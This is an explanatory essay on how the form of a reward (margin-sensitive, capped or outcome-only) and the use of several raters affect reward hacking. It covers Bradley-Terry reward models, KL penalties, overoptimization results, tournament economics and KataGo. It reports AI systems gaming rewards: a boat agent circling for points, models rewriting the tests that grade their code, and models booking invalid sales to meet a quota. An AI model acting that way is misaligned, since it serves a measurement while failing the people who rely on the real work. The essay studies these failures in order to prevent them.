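# Rewarding the margin or only the outcome: how reward design affects gaming when several raters are used

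## What is being measured, and what does gaming it mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes actions that earned higher rewards more likely next time. The reward should track something the designer cares about, such as good play in a game or a useful answer to a question. Designers can seldom measure that directly, so they reward something they can measure. The system may then game the reward by learning to raise the measurement without delivering what the designer wanted. How much it can gain this way depends partly on whether the reward grows with the size of a win or registers only the win, and on whether it comes from one judge or several.

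The standard example of gaming a reward comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent (a system that acts in some environment) that researchers trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say that the point of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers trained the agent on the score, assuming that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way up the course, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

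Points and finishing were separate signals, and they conflicted. Rewarding only finishing would probably have worked better here. But points are a running total of targets hit, while finishing is a yes-or-no result of the race, so the two signals differ both in form and in what they measure. A reward for seconds saved at the finish line would also grow with the size of the win, yet circling in a lagoon would earn none of it. The boat example therefore shows that a measurement can fail to track the goal, but not that rewarding size was the mistake.

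*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the CoastRunners case as an example of reward shaping, in which designers add small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping leaves the best strategy unchanged if the added rewards have a particular mathematical form, roughly one in which returning to the starting point gives no net added reward. The CoastRunners targets lacked this form because they gave new rewards on every lap.

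Five terms separate the things that the boat example runs together.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | A measurable stand-in for what the designer wants | A homework mark, standing in for learning | CoastRunners points, standing in for racing well |
| Rater | Anything that scores or judges an output | A driving examiner | A model that predicts which answer people will prefer |
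| Margin | How far a score lies above or below a rival's score or a passing bar | Three goals, in a 3–0 win | The gap between two answers' scores |
| Margin-sensitive signal | A reward that grows with the margin, without limit or up to a cap | Commission on every sale above a target | A learned model's raw score for an answer |
| Outcome-only signal | A reward that depends only on win or loss, or pass or fail | A fixed bonus for reaching the target | Credit for a program only if it passes every test |

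A *bounded* signal cannot exceed a fixed maximum, however large the margin. A capped sales commission is bounded, but it is still margin-sensitive below the cap. A *panel* is several raters whose judgements a formula combines into one reward. *Inflation* means raising a measured score without raising the quality it stands for, as when a salesperson books a sale that the customer will cancel next week. Both better work and inflation can increase a margin, and the margin alone is not enough to tell which one did.

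### From votes to a score

For language models, the rater is often another model. The system being trained is called a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output, such as a chatbot's possible answers to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, describes the usual training method. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask human raters which they prefer. They then train a *reward model*, a network that scores each answer, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. They then train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

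The link between votes and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is a logistic function of the score difference, so adding ten to every score doesn't change either answer's chance of winning. With equal scores, each answer wins half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73 percent chance of winning, two points 88 percent, and five points 99.3 percent. The votes are therefore noisy when the scores are close. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew 300,000 simulated votes from this formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, and about a third of them went to the lower-scoring answer.

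Each vote is an outcome-only judgement, since the rater picks A or B without saying how much better it is. The score fitted to these votes has no upper or lower limit, and the usual recipe rewards the policy with the score itself rather than the probability of winning a vote. Standard practice thus turns win-or-lose judgements into a margin-sensitive reward. For example, when a lead grows from five points to ten, the predicted probability of winning a vote rises only from 99.3 percent to 99.995 percent, while the reward rises by five points.

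A reward model can also give badly wrong numbers to answers unlike any that its raters compared. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for straying from the model it started as. The charge is a *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence: take the answers the new policy gives, and average the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was at the start. Training then maximises expected reward minus $\tau$ times this divergence, where $\tau$ sets how dear straying is. The best possible policy under that objective has a simple form, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives as

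$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

The margin between two answers' scores enters the exponent directly. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scored answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\tau = 1$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $\tau = 0.1$.

*Best-of-n* selection is a cruder method that doesn't train the policy. The developer samples $n$ answers from the model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. With a single rater, the margins between scores don't affect the choice, because the same answer comes first under any rescaling that preserves the order. If the developer averages several raters' scores before choosing, margins matter because one extreme score can outweigh several mild ones.

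### Two names for gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. The definition also covers human behaviour, such as a student copying a classmate's homework.

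*Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers, or fails to serve, the true goal. Many researchers use the term interchangeably with *specification gaming*, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) separates the two by when the behaviour occurs. It uses "reward hacking" mainly for what a model learns to exploit during training, and "specification gaming" for when a finished model exploits a flaw in the task it is given. One of its tests casts the model as a salesperson who is short of quota on the last day of the quarter and has a tool for recording sales. Booking an invalid sale games the quota, though it earns no training reward. The distinction matters because the form of a reward affects a model during training, while the gaming may appear afterwards, as it did in most of the paper's eight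 settings for every frontier model tested.

Krakovna and colleagues also distinguish *reward tampering*, in which a system alters the mechanism that produces its reward, for instance by overwriting a stored score. Capping a reward or adding raters changes what an untampered score is worth, but does not protect a score that the system can overwrite.

### Can any proxy be safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions, one the proxy and the other the true goal. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

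$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form a *hackable* pair if some change of behaviour raises one and lowers the other. If no such change exists, the pair is *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores one point on the proxy, while cleaning just the other two rooms scores zero. The owner gets one point from the first option and two from the second, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, and the robot must either clean a room or leave it, the pair is unhackable. A point gained on the proxy is also a point gained for the owner, and neglecting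 the kitchen loses at most one point, so a higher proxy score never leaves the owner worse off.

The second proxy stops being safe once policies can randomize. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, at half a point to zero, even though its true value is half a point and the second's is one.

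This is a small instance of a general theorem. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may randomise), two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. Their abstract mentions only the first case; in the second, the proxy is as good as the true reward. The theorem holds because expected reward is linear: it is the sum of the reward for each action in each situation, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. Each policy can be pictured as a point whose coordinates are those frequencies, and each reward function as a slope with the same tilt everywhere. Unless one slope is flat or both tilt in the same direction, from any point with room around it there is a step that goes uphill on one and downhill on the other. Randomised policies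 fill the space without gaps, so there is always room for such a step. The same is true if we keep only the policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, since they also fill a region with some volume. A finite list of policies does have gaps, and Skalse and colleagues show that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist in that case.

The theorem applies to outcome-only rewards as much as to any other kind. If essays have a true quality from 0 to 10 and the pass mark is 5, a policy that always writes essays worth 4 never passes. A policy that writes a 5 half the time and a 0 otherwise passes half the time, so an outcome-only reward gives it a higher score even though its average quality is only 2.5. Neither keeping nor discarding the margin can therefore make a proxy safe in this strict sense.

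Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. A hackable pair does not guarantee hacking, because training may never come near the bad policies. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviours that are excellent by the true reward but score poorly on the proxy. These are mostly harmless. For example, solving climate change would score poorly on a dishwashing proxy, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to do it.

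Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition that is easier to use on a real system. Their *base policy* is the behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as cars drive in ordinary ways, but the correlation breaks once training pushes speed hard. The definition also explains the purpose of a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the behaviour for which the proxy was a fair guide. However, the definition misses some inflation, because a policy that slightly improves the true reward and inflates the rest of its score does not count as reward hacking.

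### Overoptimization

The best-known measurement of the process is from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human votes are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and called its score the "gold" score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

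The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, reached a peak, and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under best-of-n followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ captures the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. The peak comes at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, and more votes helped too, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. A KL penalty acted like stopping early: it did not buy a better gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

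Random error cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, and the gold score still never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

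The best-of-n half of the experiment also shows that overoptimization can occur without a reward for the size of the lead. With one rater, best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer, regardless of its margin, and the gold score still fell.

These results date from the GPT-3 period and used a model in place of the human, so they don't capture any gap between what people vote for and what they actually want. Aouad and colleagues have since rerun the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and newer proxies, varying the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. They found that the peak gold gain rises in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which grows very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40 percent. More votes do make a proxy safer to optimize against, but removing the problem this way would take a very large amount of data.

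Before these measurements were made, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had listed changing the reward's form and changing the number of raters as preliminary approaches to reward hacking, without experiments. It suggested that capping the maximum reward might be enough in some cases, because a cap removes the attraction of strategies with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. But a cap does not stop a cleaning robot that earns full marks for seeing no mess from closing its eyes. The paper also noted that the cap may have to apply to the total reward rather than to each step. CoastRunners supports this. A limit on the points for any one target would not reduce the lagoon's advantage relative to the race, whereas a limit on total points, set at what a completed course earns, would remove that advantage, although the boat would still earn nothing extra for finishing.

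The other entry is to combine several rewards, by averaging them or taking their minimum or quantiles, which may be harder to hack than any single reward. Amodei and colleagues caution that some bad behaviours may affect all the rewards in a correlated way. For example, a cleaning robot would find it harder to blind three cameras than one, but if it sweeps the dirt under a rug, all three will show a clean floor.

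## How does the form of a reward set the pressure to inflate a score?

The case for capping a reward depends on how much extra reward an agent earns by inflating its score slightly. A model with one agent and one rater is enough to show how the form of the reward changes that amount.

Suppose the rater measures a margin $m$, which is the agent's true lead in quality, $q$, plus its inflation, $i$. Inflation costs effort $C(i)$, and each further unit costs more than the one before. A salesperson might begin by booking an order that a friendly customer will cancel, which is easy, and end up forging signatures, which isn't. If a margin of $m$ earns a reward $R(m)$, the agent chooses $i$ to make $R(q+i) - C(i)$ as large as possible. More inflation pays as long as the reward rises faster than the cost, so the agent stops where the two slopes are equal:

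$$R'(q+i) = C'(i)$$

The left-hand side is the *pressure to inflate*, the extra reward that a small amount of inflation earns at a given margin. The right-hand side depends on how easy the rater is to fool. A designer who can't make the rater harder to fool can still choose $R$.

The table shows the pressure to inflate a score under four forms of reward, when the scores are level and when the agent is 2 or 4 points ahead.

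| Form of reward | $m = 0$ | $m = 2$ | $m = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: one point per point of margin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear, capped at a margin of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logistic: $1/(1+e^{-m})$ | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| Win/loss, noise of 1 | 0.40 | 0.054 | 0.0001 |
| Win/loss, noise of 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.027 |

In the win/loss rows, the rater misjudges the margin by a normally distributed error with the standard deviation shown. The agent gets one point if it wins and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is its chance of winning. A little inflation helps only if the agent would otherwise have lost narrowly. The chance of this, per unit of inflation, is the probability density of the noise at $m$, which is high when the scores are close and tiny when the lead is large compared with the noise.

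The logistic reward belongs to the same family. It is the Bradley-Terry probability of winning a vote, so an agent that earns one point per vote won receives a logistic reward on average. The implied noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the logistic row resembles the last row.

Less noise concentrates the pressure in close contests. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the pressure is 0.80 in a tie and 0.0003 at a lead of 2. More noise lowers the pressure in close contests but raises it for agents with comfortable leads. For any given lead, the pressure is highest when the standard deviation of the noise equals the lead.

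Suppose the marginal cost of inflating a score by $i$ points is $i/2$. An agent with a true lead of 4 then inflates by 2 points under the linear reward, by about 0.03 under the logistic one, and not at all under the capped one. With a true lead of 2, the agent inflates by 1 point under the capped reward and stops when it reaches the cap. In a tie, the capped reward produces as much inflation as the linear one.

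These numbers depend on the units of the reward. Rescaling a reward changes the pressure on every agent by the same factor, but it doesn't change which agents face the most pressure, because that depends on the reward's shape. For example, if we multiply the logistic reward by four, its pressure in a tie matches the linear reward's, but at a lead of 4 it is still only 7 percent of the linear reward's.

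The same slope also rewards honest improvement, since a point of real quality raises $m$ as much as a point of inflation. If the effort needed for one more point of either rises in proportion to the amount already produced, halving the slope everywhere halves both. A flatter reward makes the agent try less hard overall, but how it splits its effort depends on how hard real improvement is relative to inflation.

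Finally, the slope of a reward describes only small steps, so a flat stretch doesn't protect against an exploit large enough to jump over the steep part. With a win/loss reward and a noise of 0.25, an agent that is one point behind faces a pressure of only about 0.0005. If it inflates its score by 1.5 points in one step, however, it wins 98 percent of the time. Its expected reward is then 0.98, which exceeds the 0.56 that the inflation costs under the assumptions above.

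### Tournaments

Economists worked out the noisy win/loss case decades ago, for employees. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, compared piece rates, which pay for each unit of output, with contests for a fixed prize, such as a promotion. In their contests a worker's output is skill plus luck. The worker with the higher output gets $W_1$, the other gets $W_2$, and the margin of victory does not affect pay. If workers $j$ and $k$ have skills $\mu_j$ and $\mu_k$, worker $j$ invests in skill until

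$$(W_1 - W_2)\, g(\mu_j - \mu_k) = C'(\mu_j)$$

where $g$ is the density of the difference between the two workers' luck. This is the slope condition again, with the gap between the prizes setting its scale. If each worker's luck is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $g(0) = 1/(2\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$, so halving the luck doubles the pressure in an even contest. Lazear and Rosen add that a fixed standard has the same incentive effects as a rival, which extends the argument from winning and losing to passing and failing.

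Lazear and Rosen's main result is that a contest can produce exactly the same investment as a piece rate when workers are evenly matched and risk-neutral. The employer only has to set the prize gap to $V/g(0)$, where $V$ is the value of a unit of output. The pressure is then the same under both schemes in a tie, but under the contest it weakens as one worker pulls ahead. With $\sigma = 1$, it falls to 37 percent of the piece rate's at a lead of 2 and to under 2 percent at a lead of 4. Accordingly, they find that contests between workers of unequal ability are generally inefficient, because one type invests too much and the other too little.

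They also faced the problem of large jumps. If chance plays too small a part, the slope condition no longer identifies the worker's best choice, and there may be no stable pattern of investment. They write, "Contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor."

Contests also have an advantage when the rater is biased. If a supervisor overrates everyone by the same amount, the error raises piece-rate pay but cancels out when two workers are compared. But comparison does not remove an error that favours one contestant, as inflating a score does.

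Lazear and Rosen's workers can raise their output only by becoming more skilled, so they have nothing to inflate. Later economists added sabotage, which improves a contestant's relative position by damaging a rival. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) reviews this work. In the standard model, a contestant sabotages until the marginal cost of sabotage equals the prize gap multiplied by the marginal increase in the chance of winning. The incentive to widen the margin is the same as with inflation, although sabotage really does lower the rival's output.

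Some evidence from sport fits the model's prediction that the pressure peaks in close contests. In British handicap races, the better horses carry more weight to make the race closer. Brown and Chowdhury found that the handicaps made the top-ranked horse less likely to win, but also made jockeys more likely to bump or obstruct other horses. In *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, Riyanto and Wang similarly find in a theoretical model that sabotage can be more pronounced when the two players are close in productivity.

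When Spain's football league raised the reward for a win, and so widened the gap between prizes, teams fielded more attackers and more defenders and committed more fouls. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta read this as an increase in both honest effort and sabotage. In 1989, Edward Lazear proposed narrowing the gap to reduce sabotage, but this also weakens the motive to work. Even removing the gap may not end sabotage. In a laboratory experiment by Charness and colleagues, people on a fixed wage who could see their ranking still spent resources on spoiling others' results, though they earned nothing extra by it. This suggests that people care about rank for its own sake, a motive the model leaves out.

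Contestants may also change the noise themselves. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) lets them choose both the average and the variability of their output, and finds that they take too much risk and put in little effort. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) explains that when luck matters more, differences in effort matter less to who wins, so both contestants can ease off. In the table, this moves them from the row with a noise of 1 to the row with a noise of 2, which halves the pressure in a tie. Overconfident players may do the opposite, because each believes he is the favourite and extra luck would put his lead at risk. Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the contestant with the most moderate output, which removes the attraction of extreme results.

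### Mixing the margin with the outcome

Lazear and Rosen remark in a footnote that combining a standard with a piece rate must be better than using either alone. A worker below the standard would get a flat sum, and a worker above it would be paid by the unit. The flat sum deals with very bad output, for which an employer can't always charge the worker in full. It doesn't reduce score inflation by workers safely above the standard, because they still face the full piece rate.

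A more common kind of mixture adds the two signals together. Give weight $w$ to a linear reward with slope $a$, and weight $1-w$ to the outcome, where $P(m)$ is the chance of winning:

$$R(m) = w\,a\,m + (1-w)\,P(m)$$

$$R'(m) = w\,a + (1-w)\,P'(m)$$

For an agent far ahead, $P'(m)$ is close to zero, so the pressure is close to $wa$. In a mixed reward, lowering the weight $w$ therefore reduces the pressure on such an agent proportionally, but some pressure remains as long as $w$ is above zero.

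With $a = 1$, a weight of 0.2 on the margin and the logistic reward for the outcome, the pressure is 0.40 in a tie, 0.28 at a lead of 2 and 0.21 at a lead of 4. At a lead of 4, the pressure is about a fifth of that under the pure linear reward, but twelve times that under the pure logistic one. With the same costs as before, an agent with a true lead of 4 inflates its score by about 0.4 points, compared with 2 under the linear reward and 0.03 under the logistic.

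If we cap the linear part at a margin of 3, the pressure at a lead of 4 drops to 0.014, all of it from the logistic part. The cap has to be close to the margins that honest work can reach, because a much higher cap would let the agent inflate its score until the margin reached the cap.

The difference between a small weight and a cap grows when inflation doesn't get harder with repetition. In CoastRunners, each lap of the lagoon cost the boat about as much as the last. Suppose an exploit costs a constant 0.05 per point of margin. Under the logistic reward, inflation stops paying at a margin of about 2.9, where the slope has fallen to 0.05. Under the mixture with a weight of 0.2, the slope never falls below 0.2, so the agent has no reason ever to stop. Cutting the weight to 0.04 brings the stopping point back, at a margin of about 4.5. With an uncapped linear part, then, the weight has to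 be lower than the cost of the cheapest exploit that the agent can repeat, and the designer seldom knows that cost. (How much weight the margin deserves also depends on how much honest information it carries.)

### What a KL penalty does with the slope

A language model in training doesn't pay for inflation in effort. Its main cost is the KL penalty for straying from the starting model. At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so the quantity

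$$R(y) - \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

must be the same for every answer $y$. Solving for $\pi^*$ gives the formula from the previous section, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{R(y)/\tau}$.

Suppose two answers are equally good and were equally likely before training. One has a measured margin of 4, and the other has a margin inflated to 6. The table shows the odds of the inflated answer against the plain one after training, at two penalty strengths.

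| Form of reward | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.4 | 485 million |
| Mixture, 0.2 linear and 0.8 logistic | 1.5 | 62 |
| Logistic | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| Linear, capped at 3 | 1 | 1 |

A weaker penalty can undo the benefit of a small weight on the margin. The linear part's effect on the policy depends only on the ratio $w/\tau$, so a weight of 0.2 with $\tau = 0.1$ tilts the policy towards large margins as strongly as a weight of 1 with $\tau = 0.5$.

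Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, make the same comparison for two answers that beat a reference answer 99 percent and 99.9 percent of the time, a difference a human would hardly notice. If the reward is the raw Bradley-Terry score, training with $\tau = 1$ multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by about 10. They suggest rewarding the logarithm of the chance of beating the reference instead, which lowers the factor to 1.01. They derive the logarithm by seeking a policy that gives the starting model's answers on condition that they are good, meaning better than the reference. With $\tau = 1$, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so training multiplies each answer's probability by its chance of being good.

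This reward is close to linear for answers much worse than the reference and flattens out for better ones. Its slope is the chance of losing to the reference, which is 0.98 for an answer 4 points behind, 0.5 for a tie and 0.018 for an answer 4 points ahead. The plain logistic reward is almost flat at both ends, so it rewards improving a very bad answer hardly more than improving a very good one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, their version reduced shortcuts such as needless lists. If the reference is too weak, the reward flattens before the answers are any good, and if it is too strong, the reward behaves like the raw score. Wang and colleagues found that the 85th percentile of the starting model's own answers was a good default.

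The exponential also shows how an exploit that is very rare at the start can take over. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a starting model that gives a bad answer with a small probability $\epsilon$, and a rater that overrates every bad answer by a margin $\gamma$ relative to good ones. Training multiplies the odds of a bad answer by $e^{\gamma/\tau}$, so bad answers become the majority once

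$$\frac{\gamma}{\tau} > \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

If one answer in a thousand is bad, the right-hand side is 6.9. With $\tau = 1$, the rater has to overrate bad answers by about 7 points before they dominate, but with $\tau = 0.1$, an error of 0.7 points is enough. An ordinary audit would probably miss the problem, because a sample of 300 answers from the starting model has a 74 percent chance of containing no bad answer. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore recommend checking the rater on answers that optimisation would make more common. In their experiments with clinical notes and flattering answers, corrections based on such samples reduced reward hacking, while corrections based on the starting model's own answers did not.

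A bounded reward limits $\gamma$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rater can't overrate an answer by more than one point, so an exploit that starts at one in a thousand can't become the majority unless $\tau$ is below about 0.145. A bound therefore protects against gaming only if the penalty is strong enough. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) also notes that the exponential formula requires the starting model's average of $e^{R/\tau}$ to be finite, which always holds if the reward has an upper limit or there are finitely many possible outputs. Otherwise, the objective can grow without limit, and no best policy exists.

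Developers sometimes pause training, make the current policy the new starting point, and measure the divergence from there. This weakens the penalty without changing $\tau$, because each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{R/\tau}$ again. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) finds that for diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, the effective pressure grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same result for language models, where $k$ rounds amount to dividing $\tau$ by $k$. Ten rounds at $\tau = 1$ would move us from the first column of the table to the second. In that paper's experiments, though, repeated resets gave a clearly higher true reward than simply lowering $\tau$. The formula can't explain this difference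 because it describes the best possible policy, and the route that training takes also matters.

### Exploits have to be found first

Both versions of the model assume that the agent already knows every way to inflate its score. A system in training has to find exploits by trial and error, and training can reinforce an exploit only after the system has found it. The form of the reward affects how strongly training then amplifies the exploit, but other factors determine when the system finds it.

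Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs in which small language models learned to solve programming problems in environments with a known loophole. They counted the loophole as having taken over at the step when at least half of a model's attempts used it. With the reward unchanged, this step varied a great deal with the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate. The slope argument does not explain this variation. More attempts per problem made takeover earlier, as one would expect if the model has to find the loophole by search. Reordering the same problems let training run almost twice as long before takeover. A higher rate of hacking at the start did not reliably mean an earlier takeover, although the exponential formula gives a common exploit a head start over a rare one. The timing differed even between runs with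 identical settings.

A model can also give up on an exploit and return to it later. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models that could rewrite the tests that graded their code first tried to do so and failed, then went back to solving the problems honestly, and later rewrote the tests successfully. An agent that weighed known drawbacks against a fixed reward would have picked one level of inflation and stayed there.

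Once a system has found an exploit, using it again may take very little effort. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had three frontier models play a series of games while remembering the earlier ones. The models often needed several games, with wins and losses, before they discovered a hack, but after using it once they almost always used it again. No training took place between games, so this is evidence only about finished models. Still, the pattern looks more like a one-time effort to find the hack, followed by easy repetition, than like the steadily rising effort in the basic model. When repetition is easy, an uncapped linear reward gives the agent no reason to stop.

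Search can also fail to find the honest strategy. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning did not correct language models that already scored well but missed a hidden safety goal. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before discovering the safe one.

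## What is lost when only the outcome counts, and can it still be gamed?

An outcome-only reward puts little pressure on a competitor with a comfortable lead, because a larger lead earns nothing more. It also discards anything a learner could have gained from knowing the size of the lead. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. The winner is whoever occupies or surrounds more points at the end, after the player who moves second receives an allowance, typically 7.5 points. Go lets us study this loss separately from gaming, because the rules determine the final score exactly, so a program can't inflate it, and the players' actual goal is to win.

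### Why Go programs gave points away

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself. A neural network estimated the chance of winning from each position, and a search used these estimates to pick moves. The network then learned from the moves and from the result of each game, recorded only as a win or a loss. Under this reward, a half-point win is worth as much as a 40-point win. Once a win is nearly certain, many moves have almost the same estimated value, so the choice between them is more or less arbitrary.

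A program that maximises its chance of winning loses some points by playing safe. Suppose it is 20 points ahead and has two possible moves. One gains five points but carries a 1 percent risk of losing a large group of stones and the game. The other gives up five points and carries no risk. The program picks the second move.

That is good play if only winning matters, but Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022) point out in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* that it is a problem for teaching, or for anyone who wants to know whether a better move existed. Go programmers commonly believed that the obvious remedy, training the program on the score difference instead, didn't work, and Pasqualini and colleagues found evidence that they were right. They found this even though Go involves no chance, which means that a player who always achieved the best possible score would also win every winnable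 game.

Their explanation is that a player who wants to win should treat uncertainty differently when ahead than when behind. Here is an invented example, in which the final margin is normally distributed.

| Position | Move | Expected margin | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | Steady | −5 | 3 | 5% |
| Behind | Wild | −7 | 10 | 24% |
| Ahead | Steady | +5 | 3 | 95% |
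| Ahead | Wild | +7 | 10 | 76% |

A program that maximises the expected margin plays safe when it is behind and takes risks when it is ahead. Each choice lowers its chance of winning by about 19 percentage points. Pasqualini and colleagues show that the policy with the best chance of winning picks moves that make the score more variable when it is behind. Go has no dice, but they propose that a program's prediction errors act like chance, because no program can calculate every line of play to the end. They checked this idea on AlphaZero-like software with the help of a human expert.

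### KataGo's mixed reward

Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, took a middle course with KataGo, which learns by self-play as AlphaZero did but with much less computing power. If $x$ is the final score difference, KataGo's search maximises the expected value of

$$u(x) = \text{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second grows with the score but flattens out in both directions. Its scale $b$ is the width of the board, which is 19 on a full-sized one. Its weight $c$ began at 0.5, and Wu lowered it to 0.4 after the first two days of a 19-day training run. The centre $x_0$ is the final score that the network predicts at the start of each search, so it changes during the game.

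With $c = 0.4$, the score term always lies between −0.4 and 0.4. A win is therefore worth at least 0.6 and a loss at most −0.6, so no score can make losing preferable to winning. But while the result is uncertain, the program will give up some chance of winning for a higher score. A win is worth 2 more than a loss, so each percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02. Near $x_0$, a point of score is worth about 0.013, or two-thirds of a percentage point of winning chance. The first 19 points above $x_0$ are together worth 10 percentage points, and all further points together are worth only another 10.

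In the invented example above, the wild and steady moves differ by two points of expected score. In KataGo's formula, that difference equals at most about 1.3 percentage points of winning chance. The moves' winning chances differ by about 19 percentage points, so the formula correctly favours the wild move when the player is behind and the steady move when the player is ahead.

Wu wanted KataGo to be useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, where the weaker player gets a head start. He chose a curve that flattens so that the program would improve its score in simple and likely ways. A straight line would also have rewarded it for chasing large but unlikely gains and for avoiding large but unlikely losses. He adds that the score term gives the program something to learn from in positions where the winner is already clear.

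The moving centre preserves that last benefit. If $x_0$ stayed at zero, a program 57 points ahead would gain only a tenth as much from another point as it would in an even game. Re-centring restores the full slope at any lead. This is harmless in Go, where the score is exact. With a rater that can be fooled, it would also restore the incentive to inflate the score, which a flattening curve is supposed to remove.

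### Learning from the margin without rewarding it

KataGo also uses the score for something other than reward. In AlphaZero's method, a whole game yields one noisy win-or-loss result for training the estimates of winning chances. Wu also trained the network to predict the final score difference and which player would own each point on the board. He gives the example of a game that the program loses mainly because it misjudged one corner. The result alone doesn't show which part of the evaluation was wrong, but comparing the predicted and actual owner of each point produces a large correction in that corner and little elsewhere.

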